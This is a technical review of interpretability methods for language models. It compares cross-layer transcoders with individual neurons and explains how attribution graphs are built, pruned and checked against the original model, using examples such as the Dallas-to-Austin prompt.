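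Path length probably explains why one score differs so much and the other so little. If each step loses about a fifth of the influence to error nodes, about 60 per cent remains after 2.3 steps and about 40 per cent after 3.7. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. All these figures come from single example graphs, but the researchers also averaged the scores over a set of ordinary texts. There, too, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method.

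But shorter paths can misrepresent how the model works. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other through several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so if the original model works that way, the CLT reaches the right answer through different steps than the model.

A harder test is to run the model with all its MLPs replaced. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model and found that its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude tokens that were too easy. The match would probably be higher on unfiltered text, much of which is easy to predict. The test also leaves out tokens the model gets wrong, which matter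 to anyone investigating failed reasoning.

Even if the replacement model matched the original model much more closely, it could not reproduce a long reasoning trace, because its text would diverge from the original's after the first few mismatches. Researchers instead keep the original model's text and add back the activity that the replacement model misses, as error nodes.

The CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders is smaller when both are trained with the same amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs then did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given quality, which offsets the difference. They add that another group might reasonably choose per-layer transcoders if it found them easier to build.

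### The case for neurons

In the same comparisons, neurons did much worse than either type of transcoder. Arora and colleagues object that the test was unfair because Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and did not report results from using neurons in place of the CLT in the same tracing procedure.

Arora and colleagues ran their own comparison on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. They scored every unit in Llama 3.1 8B by its contribution to the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and replaced the others with their average values. Then they removed the circuit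 and kept the rest. A perfect circuit has a circuit faithfulness of 1 and an ablation completeness of 0.

Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to use each neuron's activation before the MLP layer mixes the activations into an output vector for the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that output vector, and switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest that this is because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meanings with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favours the individual entries of the output vector.

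The second change was to replace integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). RelP leaves the forward pass alone but treats the nonlinear steps as linear in the backward pass. It holds attention shares and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt, and does the same for the part of each neuron's activation function that scales its input. Where two signals multiply each other, it halves the gradient so that the method does not count their joint contribution twice. The score of a neuron $v$ is then

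$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the paired sentences, and the derivative of the metric $m$ comes from the modified backward pass. This takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in the same experiments.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons, or about one in 2,300, gave near-perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality, even though those features take GPU time to train and memory to use.

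This is strong evidence against assuming that features must give smaller circuits, but the test was narrow. Most of the computation cancels out between such closely matched sentences, so the circuit has to explain only the choice between singular and plural. The test also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with CLTs. A small set of neurons may still have many connections. When the researchers selected edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to get above 80 per cent faithfulness.

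They also repeated the Dallas experiment, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer as expected. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

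Finding the same intermediate steps in a different model with different units makes both results more credible. But a person had to choose 23 neurons out of 257, and the descriptions came from an earlier project in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and the researchers kept the best. Using neurons avoids extra training, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many of them for a person to interpret easily.

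Experiments on groups of neurons also need careful controls. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons. In one small model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other questions made hardly any difference. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so they could not have carried information about the particular city.

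Yavuz got a clearer result with two-step riddles. In one about *The Lion King*, the intermediate step was "Simba" and the answer was "Scar". Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they had on a question about the first step alone. This made the model answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases across three models, while changing random neurons never did. But in many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer, so a group that changes the output may be only one of several that could.

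### Do most neurons have one job?

A neuron graph is easier to read when more of its neurons have a meaning that someone can state. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the prevailing view that few neurons do. It argued that most neurons in large models have one main job and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic ones. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view and had co-authored the InceptionV1 study that introduced those examples.

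His main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction, and he counts each direction, which he calls a pole, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

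As part of his argument, Cammarata reinterprets the old evidence. He now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes suppress it. He also thinks the circuit that seemed to hide a car among dog neurons was misread, because no later part of the network uses that combination to recover the car. He then retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data. In the last layer, where he had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network, 99 to 100 per cent were now easy to interpret.

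He proposes recursive generalisation as an explanation for the remaining polysemanticity. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each extension followed from the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job changes with how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and with what counts as one thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that the apparent jump from 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 figure, for GPT-2 XL, counted only neurons whose activity a short explanation mostly captured. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*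 reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata and modern AI tools re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. Since the model had not changed, most of the increase must come from better tools and a more lenient standard, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that he is also concerned about completeness. A researcher may understand part of what a neuron does and still miss a role it plays only in combination with others. Completeness is the more serious concern for circuit tracing, because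 a label that correctly describes a neuron's main role can still be wrong for the prompt a researcher is studying.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those blocks in each forward pass raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that a neuron graph could omit most of its nodes, although a small rise in average loss could hide greater damage to rarer skills such as long reasoning.

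The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more moderate than the essay's title suggests.

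*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so a neuron with several meanings is much less of a problem if only one of them is in use on that prompt.

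### Groups of neurons that recur

Labelling neurons one at a time would still leave hundreds of nodes for a single output. Researchers can reduce that number by finding groups of neurons that work together on many prompts, then labelling each group once and reusing the label. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do.

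The researchers ran the model on 10 million prompts and scored every neuron at the final token by its activation times the gradient of the predicted word's log-probability. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. They then used a standard network-clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into thousands of groups, which they call communities.

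One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. The researchers then removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20 per cent of all prompts. The predictions hardly changed, with a median divergence of 0.053. But removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the whole group, much as testing Name Mover Heads one at a time understates their importance in GPT-2 small.

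Shilov and colleagues checked on 10 million new prompts whether a community of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. This was true for 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. When they required a community to account for at least 12 layers, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent. They point out that some of the roughly 90 per cent of prompts with no such community for any layer may have compact mechanisms that their search missed.

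The communities they found mostly handle routine language. Of those that an AI model classified, 42.3 per cent handle common phrases and only 3.7 per cent handle retrieval and computation. The method also examines only the final token of each prompt, so it cannot find a mechanism that reads two numbers at earlier positions and adds them later. Reasoning traces depend on such mechanisms throughout, so the current communities are more useful for explaining how a model phrases a step than how it reached that step.

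### Training models to be readable

A more radical option is to change the model instead of the units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. One circuit in these models closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds one neuron in this circuit that responds to double quotes and another that responds to single quotes.

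It also describes a neuron in another sparse model that responds to verbs of speaking and has only 86 non-zero input weights. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has an input weight for each of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. With only 86 weights, a researcher can try to explain each connection separately, and unlike an attribution edge, the explanation does not depend on a particular prompt.

Models with readable neurons are also useful for testing transcoders and sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached 95 per cent faithfulness on 15 of 16 prompts. It then compared the neurons with the features learned by a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of model. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the output directions of the transcoder's features scored 0.71 and those of the autoencoder's scored 0.46.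 This supports the preference for transcoders over autoencoders in circuit work, but it also shows that a transcoder can reconstruct a layer with under 1 per cent error without recovering the layer's own units.

Sparse training has to happen when the model is made, so it cannot be used to explain a trace from an existing reasoning model. For such a model, the practical choice is still between neurons and transcoder features. Neurons need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error, but transcoder features leave far fewer active units to trace at each token.

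## Building an attribution graph for one output token

An attribution graph lays out how a model got from a prompt to its next token, with the active units as nodes and their contributions to one another and to the output as edges. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked out the core of the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They grew paths through the model one step at a time, kept only the highest-scoring paths at each length, and merged those into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues use the same kind of attribution, but they first compute the whole graph, or a large part of it, and then cut it down:

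1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activity.
2. Build a copy in which transcoder features replace the MLPs, and freeze its attention shares and normalisation factors at the stored values.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.
4. List the active features.
5. Run one backward pass from each active feature and each likely output token to find out what contributed to it.
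6. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A model that runs entirely on transcoder features often produces different outputs from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, a copy that is valid for a single prompt. At each layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the real MLP output and add the difference to the reconstruction as a constant. Every activation and output score in the copy then equals the original's.

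The copy also takes its attention pattern (all the attention shares) and its normalisation factors from the original run. A normalisation factor is a measure of the residual stream's overall size, and the model divides the stream by it before each attention or MLP block. The attention pattern and normalisation factors normally change nonlinearly with the input. Once they are constants, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, and everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

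The match is exact by construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a particular position, though it includes the information the head moved from there. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, but "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the method cannot show.

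### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Embeddings have no incoming edges because they are the input, and error terms have none because nobody knows what produced the activity that the features miss, so tracing cannot continue past them.

The same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. Haiku's largest transcoder has 235 active features per token, so the Dallas sentence would have roughly 2,350 feature nodes. A feature can receive input only from earlier layers and from its own or earlier positions, but that still allows more than a million edges.

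The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$. For two features of a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target is at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction in the stream that the target responds to. The Jacobian $J$ describes how a change at the source's position carries over to the target's position. The sum is over $\ell$ because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers before the target's.

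$J$ is a sum over every route between the two places. A step straight up the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the share of attention the head gave to the position the vector came from. If a head at the last word gave "Dallas" 30 per cent of its attention, it passes on 0.3 times the product of its OV matrix and the vector at "Dallas".

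The software computes edge weights with backward passes, so it doesn't have to enumerate these routes. For each target, it places the target's encoder vector in the residual stream at the target's layer and position, then runs a backward pass that treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs as constants. This gives a gradient at every earlier layer and position. The product of that gradient with a source's decoder vectors is the edge weight $w_{s \to t}$, so one backward pass finds all the edges entering a node. Because the gradient cannot pass through the MLPs, each edge measures only a direct effect. If one feature affects another through a third, the effect appears in the graph as a path of two edges.

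A feature's pre-activation $h_t$ is its value before the threshold. The encoder computes it as a weighted sum over the residual stream, and the stream is a sum of what earlier nodes wrote to it, so the incoming edges add up exactly:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

An invented example graph has three nodes: the embedding of "Dallas" ($D$), a Texas feature ($T$), and a feature that promotes the word "Austin" ($S$). An embedding has no activation of its own, so we set its $a$ to 1.

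- The weight from $D$ to $T$ is 4, so the edge is $1 \times 4 = 4$. That is the Texas feature's only input. It is above the threshold, so the feature is active at 4.
- The weight from $T$ to $S$ is 0.75, so the edge is $4 \times 0.75 = 3$.
- The weight from $D$ to $S$ is 1, so the edge is $1 \times 1 = 1$.

The pre-activation of $S$ is $3 + 1 = 4$. Three quarters of it comes through Texas and one quarter directly from "Dallas". A node in a real graph can have hundreds of incoming edges, many of them negative and some from error terms.

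Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stress that these values are exact, given the frozen attention and normalisation, whereas attribution patching only estimates the effect of swapping an activation. But knowing exactly what each node contributed on this run is not enough to predict the effect of every change to it. Suppose the Texas feature has a threshold of 2.5 and a researcher halves the signal from "Dallas". The feature's input drops to 2, which switches it off, and $S$ falls from 4 to 0.5 instead of the 2 expected by simple proportion.

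### Measuring influence along all paths

Direct edges alone are a poor guide to a node's influence. In the invented graph, "Dallas" has the weakest direct edge to $S$, although everything in the graph ultimately depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up each node's influence along every path.

They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Let $A$ now stand for the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $A^2$ give the strength of all two-step paths, because the strength of a path is the product of its edges. $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and so on. The total is the influence matrix

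$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the series comes to an end, and a single matrix inversion gives the same answer. With the nodes in the order $D$, $T$, $S$, the invented graph gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

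The bottom row contains the influences on $S$. "Dallas" now scores 1, with 0.25 from the direct edge and 0.75 from the path through Texas. The Texas feature scores 0.75.

In practice, a graph usually has several output nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for the method, includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer tokens cover 95 per cent of the probability. A node's overall score is its average influence on these outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

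Taking absolute values discards the sign. If one feature adds 5 to a target and another subtracts 5, they cancel, but both score highly. This is reasonable for deciding which nodes to keep, since a researcher would want to see both, but an influential node may have worked against the model's answer.

### Pruning the graph

The algorithm prunes the graph in two steps. It first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. It then recomputes the influences in the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to the node it leads to by that node's influence. In the invented graph, with $S$ as the output, the two edges of the Texas path would score 0.75 each and the direct edge 0.25. The algorithm keeps the top edges until they account for about 98 per cent of the total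 score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

One published comparison shows the effect of different node thresholds on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Its graph completeness scores are calculated as if removed nodes were error terms.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
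|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The most influential nodes account for most of the score. The first 27 give a score of 0.58, and the next 28 add 0.12. Raising the score from 0.83 to 0.87 takes 99 more nodes. The default graph still leaves 30 per cent unexplained by this measure, and the missing part may matter to the question a researcher is asking.

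With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though these factors depend on prompt length. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Graphs pruned at the same threshold can differ greatly in size. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma-2 2B and a node threshold of 0.7, the same as in the bottom row of the table. Their graphs had around 585 features each, and they had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get between 40 and 80. The models, prompts and transcoders all differ between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in size.

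### Expanding only the most influential nodes

It is wasteful to run thousands of backward passes and then throw away nine tenths of the nodes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use an adaptive version that builds the graph outwards from the answer:

1. Run backward passes from the output tokens to find the nodes that contribute to them directly.
2. Estimate every node's influence from the edges found so far, treating nodes whose inputs are still unknown as error terms.
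3. Run backward passes from the most influential of those nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a set number of expanded nodes.

Skipping the backward pass for some nodes saves compute. These nodes can still appear in the graph as sources, but the graph doesn't show what activated them. Early estimates of influence can also be wrong, because a feature that acts only through nodes that haven't had a backward pass yet appears to have no influence.

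By default, circuit-tracer expands at most 7,500 feature nodes and runs its backward passes in batches of 256, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A graph that reaches the limit thus takes about 30 batched backward passes. Hanna and colleagues explain that the limit matters because longer inputs have more active features, which slows the tracing and eventually makes the table of edges too large to store.

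### The Dallas example

The Dallas sentence became the standard demonstration of the method. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted their Claude 3.5 Haiku graph of the sentence by looking at the text that activated each feature and grouping related features into supernodes by hand.

The supernodes form two chains that meet at the answer. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote features for saying "Austin". In the other, "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, including "Austin". A direct edge also links the "Dallas" features to those for saying "Austin", as one would expect if the model had also memorised that the two names go together.

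The analysis so far describes the replacement model. To test it in Haiku itself, the researchers inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

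Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento", which is stronger evidence than inhibition alone. Damaging a model in almost any way can make it give a wrong answer, but here the researchers predicted which wrong answer it would give. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut to "Austin" was still available, but changing the intermediate step overrode it. The swap can't show how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. Swaps that brought in places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

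Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma-2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times the activity they had on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. These results should be read with caution because the model would rarely if ever produce such extreme feature activity by itself.

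Patel and colleagues tested whether the Dallas graph was typical. They wrote 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and used a language model to group the features. This produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Two of the other three contained suitable features that the language model had failed to group, so only one pruned graph lacked features for the step. Setting these supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

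However, questions about capitals seem to suit the method unusually well. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

### The same prompt traced with neurons

Arora and colleagues traced the question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without transcoders. They also score the nodes before computing edges, whereas Ameisen and colleagues find the edges first and use them to work out which nodes matter. To score the nodes, Arora and colleagues add up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and use one backward pass to estimate how much each neuron contributed to that total through all paths. They keep every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent and compute edges only among those.

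This gave the 257 neurons from which the researchers picked their 23, after they had excluded 12 others by hand. The six groups differ in size:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say "Austin" | 3 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |

When the researchers suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capital of a different state. Of the groups they suppressed, only "state" did not change the top answer.

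The table makes the labels look more accurate than they are. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Together they may be enough to signal a Texan city, but neither detects Dallas specifically. The researchers also knew from the earlier study which groups to expect, so the match with Haiku is only weak evidence that these six groups are the natural way to divide up the computation. More than 90 per cent of the traced neurons are in none of the six groups.

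### One graph explains one token

The Dallas graph ends at "Austin". If the model continued with "which lies on the Colorado River", the graph would not explain any of those words. Each would need its own output nodes, backward passes and pruning. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as suited to any behaviour that a researcher can express as a single next-token prediction. They add that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into one account of how a model does a task.

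A graph can still reveal something about later words if the model has prepared for them. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because "accountant" should follow. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for "an", features for "accountant" are already active and feed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to produce "an" where it was correct. Performance improved sharply when the researchers multiplied the features by five on sentences the model had got wrong.

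That graph explains only why the model wrote "an". Producing "accountant" would take another forward pass, and explaining it would take another graph. Even for "an", only a small share of the influence flowed through the planning features. Much of the rest probably came from features that are active when an article is due and promote "a" and "an" alike. Researchers who only want to know why the model chose "an" over "a" can use circuit-tracer to trace the difference between the two tokens' logits instead of each logit separately.

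In longer texts, the choice of token largely determines what the graph can explain. Suppose a model works out a sum, writes "so the total is 95", and ends with "Answer: 95". A graph for the final "95" may lead straight back to the embedding of the first "95" and stop there, since embeddings have no incoming edges. The graph would correctly explain the last token but contain nothing about the addition. To find out how the model added the numbers, the researcher would have to trace the first "95".

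### Open-source tools

Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme built the library, and the research group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph without writing code. At launch, the tools worked with two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B.

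The library finds graphs, displays them, and lets researchers label features and test interventions. It does not train transcoders, so someone has to supply a set for each model. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model, it keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models.

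A new version released in January 2026 is no longer restricted to selected architectures. It works with any language model in the standard Transformers library, provided that the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). The PyPI page lists ready-made per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion. It also lists a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

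A group called OpenMOSS addresses the missing explanation of attention by replacing the attention layers, as well as the MLPs, with interpretable units. Neuronpedia added the group's graphs in April 2026, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows the Dallas graph in this form. For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another, information that frozen attention leaves out. So far this works only for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than the largest that circuit-tracer can handle.

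Since August 2026, Neuronpedia has run its circuit tracing on a new open-source engine, which Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing: interp-engine* as a faster way to read and change a model's internal activity. When running the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the engine processed text more than 40 times as fast as the standard Transformers library. Lin does not give a separate speedup for building attribution graphs.

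*CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides code that traces neurons, groups them and describes each group, and applies it to models as large as Qwen3 32B.

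## Checking and labelling the graph

An attribution graph matches the model's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the graph shows how the model reached that output. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's, and the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers therefore have to test the graph against the original model. They also have to work out what its nodes mean, which can take an hour or two per graph.

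### Scores for circuits and scores for graphs

Researchers test a circuit $C$ by switching off parts of the original model $M$ and measuring the behaviour $m$, for example as a logit difference. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Ablation completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is gone and everything else works normally:

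$$K(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every component switched off. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything off. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the model without the circuit gives 0.8, circuit faithfulness is 0.9 and ablation completeness is 0.2, where a perfect circuit would score 1 and 0 respectively.

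Both scores are necessary because models contain backup components. If either of two heads can supply the answer, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its ablation completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because the other head still supplies the answer when the circuit is removed. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small were nearly this replaceable, since knocking out all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5 per cent. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues analyse circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Two interchangeable heads would form an OR gate.

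The graph completeness score measures something else, and for this score higher is better:

$$G = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

$I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output, and $e_t$ is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. The calculation uses only the graph and changes nothing in the model, so a graph can score 0.8 and still describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

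### Perturbing the original model

To test whether the model uses the mechanism shown in a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Cross-layer features complicate this test because they write to many layers. If a researcher adds a feature's contribution at layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3, which would count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers and holding them fixed there. Later layers then respond normally, except that attention keeps its original pattern.

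Researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded what happened to the features downstream. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement between the two rankings. Relatively few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect. Influence along all paths predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges did.

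Some of that agreement is built in. With attention frozen, a direct edge and the intervention that tests it use the same fixed weights, so the experiment will almost certainly confirm the edge. Indirect effects are a better test. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but it will weaken C only if the graph is right about B's effect on C.

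Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in its local replacement, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their sizes already differed noticeably. Both errors grew over the following layers. The error in size grew much faster, perhaps because the replacement keeps its normalisation factors constant while the original recalculates them. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. A graph is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of a change over the next few layers, but it becomes much less reliable many layers later.

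Published interventions still succeed, partly because the tests are easier to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, choose the range of layers with the largest effect, and check only whether the activity of other groups rises or falls as expected. They often have to push features well beyond their normal activity, as in the Dallas swap.

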